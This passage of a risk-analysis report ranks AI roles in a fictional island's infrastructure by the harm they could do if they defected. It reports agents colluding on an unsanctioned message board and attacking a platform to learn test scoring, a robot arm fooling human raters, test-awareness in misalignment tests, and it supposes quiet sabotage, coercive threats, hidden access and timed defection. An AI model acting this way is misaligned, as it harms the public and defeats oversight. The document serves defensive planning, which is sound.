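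There are better reasons to expect correlated defection. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if training gave one copy hidden aims, the others probably have them too. The copies could all react to the same public event without exchanging messages, and they might also find ways to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. It also found that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how a test was scored.

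However, copies in different roles have different instructions, tools and information, and some customers train their copy further. Two systems that each aim to increase their own influence are rivals, even though they have the same kind of aim. To act together, systems from different developers would also have to trust each other, or at least predict each other well, while people watched for signs of trouble.

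This disagreement is about how likely each role is to defect at a given moment if the model they share has hidden aims. Suppose that probability is d, the model has hidden aims with probability m, and, if it does, the roles defect independently of one another. One particular role then defects with probability md, and two particular roles both defect with probability md², so once one role has defected, the chance that another particular role does too is d. If a model with hidden aims held 100 roles and d were 0.05, about five would defect, and there is less than a 1% chance that none would. People would probably get a warning while most of the systems were still working for them. If d were 0.9, about 90 would defect at once.

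Nobody has measured d, and it can't be calculated from error rates. Tests that put many copies of a model into different roles and give them all the same opportunity to misbehave would come closer to measuring it, although a model that recognised the test might behave well. Until better evidence exists, it seems reasonable to treat roles filled by the same model as a group that could defect together, and to show how the ranking changes if models from different developers defect with them.

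### Searching for the worst group

The beta factor describes failures that happen by chance. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, argue that random failure is a poor guide when an intelligent opponent picks the losses. They use attacker-defender models, which have two steps:

1. The attacker chooses a set of losses, x, within a limited budget.
2. The operator sees the damage and chooses the response, y, that keeps the cost as low as possible.

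The attacker wants the set of losses that leaves the operator worst off even after the best response:

max over x of [min over y of cost(x, y)]

A defender-attacker-defender model adds an earlier step, in which a planner chooses which parts of the system to protect so that the worst remaining attack does as little damage as possible. The models assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly. Brown and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption but consider it prudent, because a less informed attacker would do no more damage.

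The island example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the threshold is again 0.7, AI systems can stop whole services, and the planner can afford one fallback that keeps an AI system from stopping its service. If an adversary controls any one role, the fallback should go to payments, which cuts the worst loss from 8 million a day to 6 million. If the adversary controls any two roles, the fallback should go to communications, which cuts the worst loss from 20 million a day to 14 million. A fallback in payments would not reduce the worst loss in that case, because losing electricity and communications would still stop every service.

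With two fallbacks, protecting communications and payments limits the loss to 8 million. If the fallbacks instead protected the worst pair, electricity and communications, the adversary would stop payments and freight, for a loss of 14 million, and the second fallback would add nothing.

Brown and colleagues found the same thing on a standard imaginary power grid with 69 lines, where the attacker could cut four and the planner could protect eight. The best defence held the cost to about $421,000 an hour, compared with $915,000 with no defence. If the planner first protected the four lines in the worst attack, then chose the other four as well as possible, the cost was $538,000, almost 28% more than with the best defence. The best defence protected only two of the four lines in the worst attack.

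Brown and colleagues point out that the best choices for two budgets may have nothing in common. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but with two trucks it would choose two other places. This is a serious problem for any ranked list, including a ranking of AI roles, because a list implies that someone with money for four safeguards should protect the top three entries and then add the next one. So a regulator should decide roughly how many roles it can protect, and how many might defect together, before asking for the list.

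These models also have limitations. In 2006, the researchers could solve the version with a planner only for a modest test grid. The models' answers also depend on how accurately they represent the services, and on the island the worst pair would change if the threshold were above 0.8. Finally, the models don't estimate how likely the worst case is, so a planner could spend the whole budget protecting against a combination of losses that is very unlikely.

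### When the adversary already holds the roles

An attacker-defender model assumes an outsider with a limited number of people or weapons, so it needs several changes before it fits AI systems. An AI model that already holds 40 roles may need little more effort to misuse all of them than to misuse one. An analyst can ask what would happen if each AI model misused every role it holds, instead of searching for the worst two or three losses. The planner's most important decision, made before any defection begins, is then which roles to give each AI model.

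The operator's response is also less dependable. The original models assume that whoever runs the system after an attack will do the best they can with what is left. If the AI system that reroutes the island's network traffic after a failure is the one defecting, it controls part of the response as well as the attack. Analysts should count only the responses that people, or systems they have good reason to trust, can carry out without the defecting system.

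The assumption of perfect knowledge becomes more realistic too. An outsider has to work out how a service runs, while an AI system in the control room may have written the emergency plan. Secrecy can help a defender. In a border-patrol example from Brown and colleagues, the chance of detecting an intruder was 0.11 with one set of visible defences, and 0.6 with a set that included hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks. But the researchers expected intruders to discover the hidden defences eventually, and it would be even harder to hide a safeguard from a system that reads the staff's email.

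A defecting system can also wait for a day when a failure would do more damage. With the island's threshold at 0.7, losing communications on an ordinary day stops nothing else and costs 3 million. During a storm that has reduced every service's support by 0.1, the same loss stops payments and then freight, and costs 17 million. If such storms cover five days a year, a failure on a random day costs about 3.2 million on average, but a defecting system could wait for a storm. Communications would then replace payments as the worst single loss. A ranking meant for defection should therefore use each group's score on the worst day operators can realistically expect.

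## Counting recovery time and the power to steer or coerce

The island's scores so far measure loss per day, so they don't distinguish a role that staff can take over within a few hours from one that takes them a week. The analysts therefore ask each operator to estimate the fallback time, which is how long it takes to restore a service without the AI system that was running it. They then multiply that estimate by the role's daily loss.

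| AI role in | Daily loss (millions) | Fallback time (days) | Total loss, output values (millions) | Total loss, safety weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 3.60 | 5 | 18.0 | 9.00 |
| Communications | 2.71 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.40 |
| Payments | 5.20 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.55 |
| Water | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| Electricity | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The fraud checker had the largest daily loss by output value, but it drops to third because bank staff can release payments by hand within half a day. The lorry dispatcher now leads by a factor of more than six. With safety weights, water overtakes payments.

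Freight's first place by output value is secure, since it would lose that rank only if planners could restore dispatch within 18 hours. Communications and payments are effectively tied, and their scores would be equal if the banks needed 12.5 hours to recover instead of 12.

The multiplication assumes that the full loss continues until the last hour and then stops. If planners restored the routes at a steady pace over the five days, the total would be half as large. But the fifth day without deliveries is probably worse than the first, because shops and hospitals run down their stocks. Operators can show more accurately how the loss changes by estimating it after an hour, a day and a week.

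### What sets fallback time

Fallback time depends first on whether anyone can still do the work. If a fifth of the island's freight planners leave each year and their replacements never learn to plan by hand, only about a third of the planners will have that skill after five years. The company's emergency plan may still list the fallback time estimated in the year it bought the AI system.

Recovery time also depends on how many people are free. Ten planners may be able to handle a quiet week but not the weeks before Christmas. Older systems help if the company has kept them running and up to date.

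Finally, the repair may need another service that has also failed. The island's planners telephone drivers to give them new routes. If one shared model stopped both the communications and freight roles, the planners couldn't start until engineers restored the network a day later. Freight would be down for six days instead of five, and the combined loss would rise from 20.7 million to 24.3 million.

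Operators could measure all this with a drill. The "Day Without Internet" that the Institute for Security and Technology proposes would be a good model, but the institute gives no results from one. Published timings for running a service without its AI systems are also hard to find. A planned drill would probably give too low a figure, because staff can prepare for it and managers can call it off if things go badly.

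### Replacing an AI supplier

Better evidence exists on how long it takes to replace one AI system with another. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court later sided with the Pentagon.

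The Pentagon found a new supplier within hours; Scientific American reported that OpenAI almost immediately announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Moving the work took much longer. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

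Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that the work on Maven, a military intelligence system run by the data company Palantir, had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that several people told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the BBC's report on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped. The whole change therefore took about seven months.

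Accounts differ on how disruptive it was to replace Claude. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reported that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations. Both men had reasons to say so. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug and play, and that removing one after integration is painful. Some users didn't want to switch. Air Force Times found some people delaying and others preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended.

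The seven-month figure is more useful as a rough guide to how long staff might have to work by hand before another AI system could take over, though an emergency would presumably overcome some of the reluctance. It is not a fallback time, because the old system kept working while its replacements arrived, whereas people would have to switch off a defecting system before replacing it.

That longer wait can matter more than the initial outage. Suppose the island's planners restore most deliveries within five days but can't match the AI dispatcher's efficiency, so a tenth of the original loss remains. At 0.36 million a day, that adds up to about 76 million over seven months, four times the loss from the first five days.

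Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. Keeping a second model ready would shorten the recovery time, as long as it did not share the fault that made people remove the first.

### Harm from a service that keeps running

A defecting system may gain more by keeping its service running than by interrupting it. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the American defence think tank CNAS, explains how misalignment can look like good performance. In one experiment, a robotic arm learned from human ratings to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the people watching thought it had grasped the object. The paper also distinguishes an unreliable system, whose errors are scattered, from a misaligned one, whose actions may all push in the same direction and which may resist correction.

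For quiet corruption, the time that matters most is how long people take to notice. Suppose the island's dispatcher wastes 3% of the value of freight, or 0.18 million a day, and nobody notices for 200 days. The direct loss would be 36 million, twice the cost of stopping outright.

Smaller errors can do more total harm because they take longer to detect. When a service's results vary randomly from day to day, halving the size of a steady shift roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. If auditors would notice the fraud checker wrongly refusing 4% of payments after 25 days, they would need about 100 days to notice 2%. By the time they noticed, the 4% error would add up to 8 million in refused payments, and the 2% error to the 16 million calculated earlier. This relationship doesn't hold if customers complain or auditors check individual decisions, which is a good reason to make complaints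 easy and to sample decisions by hand.

Tests before deployment may not help much. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed awareness that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. CNAS acknowledges that the misbehaviour seen so far has been more severe in experiments than in use.

Coercion means using the threat of harm to get something. The dispatcher could threaten to stop unless the haulage companies gave it more authority. The companies could avoid losing any output by giving in, while refusing would cost them and their customers about 18 million. The total loss from a stoppage is therefore also a rough measure of how much the dispatcher could extract by threatening one.

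But a threat also gives people a reason to prepare. *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026) proposes a method for ranking economic dependencies on hostile states, and its last step is to assess how fast the victim could adapt. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japanese companies and agencies built other supply chains and found substitutes within several years, so China's leverage shrank. If the island's hauliers responded to a first threat by training planners and cutting the fallback time to one day, refusing a second threat would cost 3.6 million.

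Steering gives no such warning, because the system keeps doing its official job well. CNAS describes a related possibility, in which a model quietly saves passwords or sets up access to outside systems so that it can act later. CNAS also expects good performance to bring wider access, since a capable intelligence analyst is more valuable with more data, and a capable planner with a connection to command systems. Steering could therefore succeed without the system breaking a rule.

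### Surveillance and denial at central points

The closest existing theory of such power concerns states. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, newcomers join the hub that everyone else uses, and leaving makes little sense unless many others leave too. A government with authority over a hub can then use it in two ways:

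- Under the panopticon effect, it reads the information that passes through the hub.
- Under the chokepoint effect, it cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it.

A government can exploit a hub only if it has the legal reach and the institutions to make the hub's operators obey. In international financial messaging, which runs largely through the SWIFT network, the United States and its allies can monitor the network and cut others off from it, as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can obtain information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to make companies cut another country off.

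Some of this applies to AI systems. Companies adopt a popular model because it is cheap and good, and may find it hard to switch later. An AI system in a central role can read what passes through it and can often refuse requests. It doesn't need a court order to make the hub comply, because it already does the hub's work.

The comparison is weaker for authority. A government's power over a bank rests on laws and police, while an AI system has only the permissions its operator gives it, which the operator or the government regulating the operator can revoke. A state can also deny access openly and withstand complaints, but an AI system that did so would risk being removed. The panopticon effect therefore probably applies better to AI systems than the chokepoint effect, because a system can read information without changing the service it provides.

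Selective denial is an exception. An outage affects everyone, but a system that handles requests one by one can refuse a few people and make the refusals look like ordinary errors. If the island's fraud checker blocked all payments to ten companies that together receive 0.05% of payments, the direct loss would be 4,000 a day, too small to affect any of the earlier rankings. The block could still ruin the companies, which might include the firm that audits the fraud checker.

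The island's analysts therefore keep a separate record of control. They add military planning to it, which they had set aside for this purpose. The ratings are judgements about invented roles.

| AI role | What it can see | Whom it can single out | Potential for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking payments for fraud | Who pays whom | Any payer or recipient | High |
| Managing network traffic | Who contacts whom, and when | Any user | High |
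| Drafting military plans | Plans and the state of the forces | Nobody directly, but it chooses which options officers see | High |
| Dispatching lorries | Who ships what | Any customer | Medium |
| Planning water supply | Water use by district | Only whole districts | Low |
| Balancing electricity | Power use by district | Nobody | Low |

The dispatcher ranks first by total loss but below three other roles in this section's ranking. Combining the two rankings into one score would require putting a price on control, in millions a day, and nobody has a sensible way to do that.

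Bromley and colleagues offer another reason to keep the record separate. Some dependencies make others easier to exploit, as when a logistics data platform lets its owner see the movements of many different goods. Such a dependency may not rank first in any single sector, but removing it helps in all of them. The AI systems that help develop other models are probably a dependency of this kind, and official lists of vital functions barely cover them.

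### Which nodes can steer a network

Control theory offers a mathematical approach to steering. Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), asked how many nodes an outside controller must drive directly to move a whole network into any state it likes. They start from the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of the nodes, A shows which nodes influence which, u lists the controller's signals, and B shows which nodes receive them. With N nodes, full control is possible only if the matrix

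(B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B)

has rank N. B gives the direct effects of the signals, AB their effects one step away, and so on, and the condition is that together these effects can move every node independently.

For example, a head office that sends the same kind of instruction to three branches can push them all up or down together, but it can't raise one and lower another at will. To do that, a controller would need the head office and any two of the branches, which makes three driver nodes out of four.

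Researchers seldom know the strength of every link, so Liu and colleagues proved a rule that uses only the map:

1. Choose as many links as possible, with no two starting at the same node and no two ending at the same node.
2. Mark every node that has no chosen link pointing to it. These are the driver nodes, and each needs its own signal.
3. Check that the signals can reach all the other nodes, and connect them to more nodes if they can't.

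This gives the smallest number of driver nodes for almost any set of link strengths. That number was about a third of the nodes in a map of the Texas power grid and 82% in a network of corporate ownership in the United States, but only one of the 77 nodes in a network inside a manufacturing company. Networks with few links and large differences between nodes needed the most driver nodes.

The researchers sorted the nodes of two kinds of computer-generated network into three groups by number of links. Driver nodes were significantly more common in the group with the fewest links than in the group with the most, the hubs. In real networks, too, driver nodes tended not to be hubs. A hub influences many nodes at once, so it is poorly suited to controlling them separately.

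On the island, two driver nodes are enough, and any of five pairs would work: electricity with communications, or either of those with payments or water. Water can be one of the two even though no other service depends on it, because unless it is driven directly, it moves together with services that share its suppliers.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, accepted the mathematics of the original model but objected to its assumption that a node keeps its present state for ever if nothing outside influences it. Most real systems drift back towards normal. Adding that tendency to the model gives every node a link to itself, and those links alone satisfy the matching rule. A single signal can then control the whole network, provided it enters at nodes that together have paths to all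 the others.

On the island, that would mean electricity alone or communications alone, both of which are hubs. Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one signal could run a power grid or a food web "neither reasonable nor practical for real-world networks" and took it as a reason to doubt this use of the method.

Later work narrows the disagreement but doesn't make the method much more useful here. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) points out that if every node returns to normal at the same fixed speed, the number of driver nodes is the same as in the original analysis. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) adds that networks need the fewest drivers when several different speeds are equally common. So the island needs two signals if all its services recover at the same speed and may need only one if they don't. The finding about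 hubs is no more certain, because *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) modelled changes on the links instead of the nodes and found that driver nodes tended to be hubs.

The definition of control is also far too demanding. It requires a controller that can move the network into every possible state, no matter how much force or how exact a knowledge of the network that takes. An AI system seeking influence might want only a larger budget or a weaker audit. Analysts shouldn't rank AI roles by this method, but it does give them a good reason to look at a few poorly connected roles before dismissing them.

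### Disruption without takeover

A serious objection to ranking AI roles by disruption at all is that disrupting a country is different from running it. An AI system that stopped the country's lorries and blocked its payments would cause a disaster, reveal itself and give everyone a reason to shut it down.

Sienicki and Sienicki support much of this objection. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Severe disruption does not by itself lead to any of them, because people live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. A country that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later.

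One reply is that people could lose control without any disaster. They might hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason, until they no longer had the knowledge or the institutions to take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count this route separately:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

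They give no numbers, but invented ones show why the last term matters. If a catastrophe has a 10% probability and leads to a permanent loss one time in 20, that route contributes 0.5% to the risk of permanent loss. If the gradual route contributes another 1%, a ranking based only on disruption covers a third of that risk.

Disruption could also help a takeover by making it harder for people to respond. After a large failure, a society may still have its engineers and equipment but be unable to get them where they are needed. People would need the communications network to organise a response to trouble in any of the other services, so the island's communications role is more worrying than it appears from its 2.7 million total.

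Sienicki and Sienicki accept that shutting down an AI system often works, particularly for a system on known machines with clear limits. But people must notice the danger in time, find all the parts involved and stop them without causing something worse. Other copies may keep running, and other people or systems may already have acted on the harmful output. Operators don't always need to understand a problem before they act, though, because automatic limits can stop a system at the first warning sign.

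The cost of stopping the system may be the hardest part. The island loses 18 million whether the dispatcher fails or the hauliers switch it off. The quiet corruption described earlier would cost 36 million if it continued, so switching the dispatcher off on suspicion of it is worth the cost only if the hauliers think the suspicion is more than 50% likely to be right. If their planners could take over in one day, switching it off would cost 3.6 million, and a probability just over 10% would be enough.

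## Testing a ranking against real outages

No country is known to have lost a vital service because the AI systems running it defected, so analysts can't check a ranking of AI roles directly. They can instead back-test the tools by applying them to past failures and checking whether the tools would have pointed to the right places. The best cases have an official inquiry or a detailed account from the operator. Four recent failures meet that standard, and a fifth, from November 2026, nearly does.

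### Two blackouts

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the American Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost load at 61,800 megawatts. Some Americans waited four days for electricity, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada lost a net 18.9 million hours of work.

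Computers at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, began failing at 14:14. Three of its high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:57, the lower-voltage network around them in northern Ohio collapsed, and by 16:12 the region's grid had split into separate islands. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed inadequate understanding of the system, awareness of its condition, tree trimming, and diagnostic support from the organisations that coordinate reliability. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) adds a lack of reactive power, which grids need to keep their voltage steady.

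Any list of lifelines would have included electricity, but a map of power lines would have left out the computers because they carry no power. The computers are the closest thing in these five cases to an AI role, since an AI system that advises control-room staff would do similar work. If an interviewer had asked how much output the utility would lose in the first hour without them, staff might well have answered "none", correctly. It would be better to ask what happens if such a system fails while other equipment is already out of service.

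The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was much faster. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. Many of the Spanish generators had also been helping to keep the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and caused more disconnections. The first major loss, of 355 megawatts, came at 12:32:57. Losses of 727 and 928 megawatts followed within 20 seconds, and four seconds after that the power lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

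Spain and Portugal lost their entire national loads, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts respectively, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Portugal took 12 hours to restore its grid and Spain took 16. Power Peak Digest reports that some early restart attempts failed.

ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Operators had just damped oscillations on the grid, which also raised the voltage. They manually switched the equipment that could have lowered it, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32. Many generators had protection settings that didn't match the rules or the grid's needs. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when power runs short, started but could not stop a failure caused by high voltage.

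The first loss was 1.4% of Spain's load, and the first three together were about 8%. A ranking of power plants by output would have put most of the units involved far down the list. One manufacturer reported that even small units, such as household solar panels, had disconnected. One such unit hardly matters alone, but thousands matter when they react the same way to the same signal. Analysts should therefore score AI systems that share a setting or rule as one group.

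The input-output model also could not have shown how a small loss would become a total one. In the form the island uses, it traces shortages from supplier to customer, and this cascade began with too much voltage. The model could still have estimated what a day without electricity would cost Spain.

### A faulty update and a cloud failure

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. In February 2024 it added a feature whose definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests, and the first few updates to use the feature, accepted any value in the last field. On 19 July an update required a particular value there, and computers crashed when they tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist.

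CrowdStrike's update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. The company has since begun releasing updates in stages, so a bad one should reach only a few customers.

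The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure that sector-level tools would have missed. Information technology isn't one of the four lifelines, and an input-output table includes a single security product only as part of its industry's total. A map linking software suppliers to their customers would have shown CrowdStrike as a hub, but only if the analyst had thought to draw one and had weighted customers by importance instead of counting computers.

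Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025 began with a database service in one region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that maintains the database's internet address. Several copies of a program update that address. One copy was running late and replaced the newest settings with old ones. Another copy then deleted the old settings during cleanup, which left the address empty, and the automation couldn't repair it.

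Engineers restored the address after two hours and 37 minutes, but most of the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with them while the database was down. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once and got stuck, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from that. Automatic health checks later removed working equipment from service until engineers turned off the function responsible. One data service wasn't fully available again until 4:05 the next morning. Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

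A centrality score on a map of Amazon's services would presumably have ranked the database highly, since so many other services depend on it. But the map might not have included every link. A defect made one way of logging in to the data service depend on the region that had failed, so customers in every region of the world lost that login method for about an hour and a half. Nobody intended that dependency, so a map drawn from design documents wouldn't include it.

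The case also shows a weakness in fallback time. The whole disruption lasted more than five times as long as the repair to the address, so even a correct prediction of the repair time would have been far too short. Operators should estimate the time needed to clear the backlog as well as the time needed to fix the original fault.

### The outages of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for almost five hours. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had made the FAA's network unstable, and that the problem spread to 17 of its 22 en route control centres. The network stabilised once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two remote sites.

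The parties still disagree about the cause. L3Harris says two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent change from copper wire to fibre made this worse. The company says years of testing had not revealed the problem, while the maker of one device says the device worked exactly as configured (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress that the first problems appeared on 21 October, when a technician tried to install new equipment (NPR, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

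Even the size of the loss is uncertain. The FAA counts 12,462 cancelled flights but doesn't attribute all of them to the stop, while Burke gives nearly 10,000. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. The delays lasted far longer than the stop because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

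The official list does well here because it counts both transport and communications as lifelines. A centrality score would probably have ranked the FAA's network highly and the equipment at a remote site very low. A record of past failures might have been more useful than either, because a misconfigured router had already delayed 820 flights in 2009.

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages within a few days of the ground stop. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, JPMorgan a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's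 outage to the rush to patch security flaws after a recent alert, and AI had helped find those flaws. The rush to patch may explain part of the cluster, but nobody has shown that it explains the other outages.

Coincidence is a reasonable alternative explanation. The research chief of Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, called the cluster "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). If serious outages happen independently, once a week on average, the chance of five or more in any one week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. If they happen once a fortnight on average, the yearly chance falls to about 1%. An analyst who hasn't recorded the normal rate can't judge whether a cluster is surprising. The same would be true if several AI systems failed in the same week and somebody suspected them of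 acting together.

### What the tools would have picked out

The inquiries didn't test any of these ranking tools. The verdicts in this table are informal comparisons made with hindsight.

| Failure | Lifeline list | Input-output model | Centrality | What a sector-level map leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Finds electricity | Finds electricity if operators supply the link strengths | Finds electricity | Control-room computers |
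| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it only on a map of software suppliers | One mismatched field in an update |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Finds electricity | Finds electricity, but not how the failure spread | Finds electricity | Small generators and their settings |
| Amazon, 2025 | Misses it | Probably misses it | Finds it on a map of cloud services | Address automation and an accidental login link |
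| FAA, 2026 | Finds transport and communications | Finds air travel if its link to communications is strong | Finds the network | Equipment at a remote site |

The source of the data matters as much as the method. RAND's multipliers come from economic accounts and rank education above electricity distribution, so they would have fit both blackouts poorly.

The lifeline list succeeded in three of five cases, but its four lifelines cover so much of the economy that it will often be right by luck. None of the tools, when applied to whole sectors, would have identified the component where the trouble began. This is a serious weakness for ranking AI roles, because a role is much closer in scale to a component than to a sector. It supports the slower approach of listing the roles within each service one by one.

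Most of these failures also followed a change, such as an update, an installation or an adjustment to the grid. So interviewers could also ask how many places an AI in each role can change at once. If a system has to change one bank at a time, people have a chance to notice a mistake at the first bank.

Famous failures make a biased test because critical service failures that do little harm rarely lead to an inquiry. For a fairer test, analysts would fix the ranking in January, record every serious outage during the year, including those that drew little attention, and compare the losses in December. The ranking would pass if outages of services near the top caused greater losses than outages of those lower down. It wouldn't have to predict which services failed, because it estimates the harm from a failure, not its likelihood. Analysts would have to agree in advance how to compare losses,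 since megawatts, crashed computers and cancelled flights have no common measure.

### Changing the inputs

Analysts can do other checks at a desk, such as sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs within a plausible range and counting how often the ranking changes. In an earlier simulation of the island, changing one guessed threshold reversed the order of electricity and communications, so the check is worth doing even on a small model.

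The island's analysts try it on their ranking by total loss, which multiplies each AI role's daily loss by its fallback time. The operators only guessed the fallback times, so the analysts test each one at half the estimate, the estimate itself and double the estimate. Five roles with three possible times each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

Freight comes first in all 243 combinations. Communications stay ahead of payments, and water ahead of electricity, in two thirds of the combinations each. The original order of all five roles therefore holds in 4/9 of the combinations, or 108 out of 243. If the analysts published that exact order, it would be wrong in more than half of them.

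A rank band gives the best and worst place a role could take. To find the best place, the analysts give the role its highest score and all the others their lowest, then do the reverse for the worst place. Communications can score at most 5.4 million, below freight's minimum of 9 million, so its best place is second. In the worst case it falls behind payments but stays ahead of water, so its band is 2–3. The table also gives the bands under the safety weights.

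| AI role in | Total loss (millions) | Range (millions) | Band, output values | Band, safety weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 18.0 | 9.0–36.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Communications | 2.7 | 1.4–5.4 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Payments | 2.6 | 1.3–5.2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Water | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 4–5 | 2–4 |
| Electricity | 0.15 | 0.08–0.30 | 4–5 | 5 |

A government could act on these bands by dealing with the lorry dispatcher first, without having to settle whether communications or payments came second.

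The bands depend on how wrong the inputs might be. If the true fallback times could be anywhere between a third and three times the estimates, freight, communications and payments would all have a band of 1–3 by output value. Errors that affect every role equally, such as all the operators being too optimistic by the same factor, don't change the order. The method also varies only the numbers the analysts thought to write down, so it would not have revealed the accidental login link at Amazon.

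### Comparing two rankings

Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It was the measure Yu and colleagues used to test their predictions about teams of AI agents. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of roles and d is the difference between a role's places in the two rankings. It equals 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

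By daily output value, the island's services rank in the order communications, electricity, payments, freight, water. Their AI roles rank in the order payments, freight, communications, electricity, water. Four services differ by two places and water by none, so Σd² is 16 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. Ranking roles instead of services therefore changes the order a great deal. Counting fallback time changes it less, since the correlation between the roles' daily losses and their total losses is 0.6.

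With only five roles, though, even 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 would score at least that high against a given ranking, so a random order would do so more than one time in six. The measure also counts a swap at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, although the people who pay for safeguards care mostly about the top. They may find it more useful to know how many of the top few roles two methods share.

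Agreement between the input-output model and the Katz scores isn't reassuring, because both use the same information. A better test would be to have a second team interview the operators again without seeing the first team's answers.

### Switching the AI off

An operator can test part of the ranking by switching an AI system off and measuring what happens. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, argues in HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* for mapping and stress-testing the systems AI relies on. The same reasoning applies to the services that rely on AI.

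Operators should write down their predictions before the test so that they can't adjust them afterwards. Suppose the island's hauliers predict that deliveries will fall by 60% without the dispatcher and that planners will need five days to restore them. The hauliers switch the dispatcher off at one of six depots, on a day the planners don't know in advance, and agree to switch it back on if food or medicine runs late. The planners take seven days to restore deliveries instead of the predicted five. On the fourth day, the water company calls because its treatment chemicals haven't arrived.

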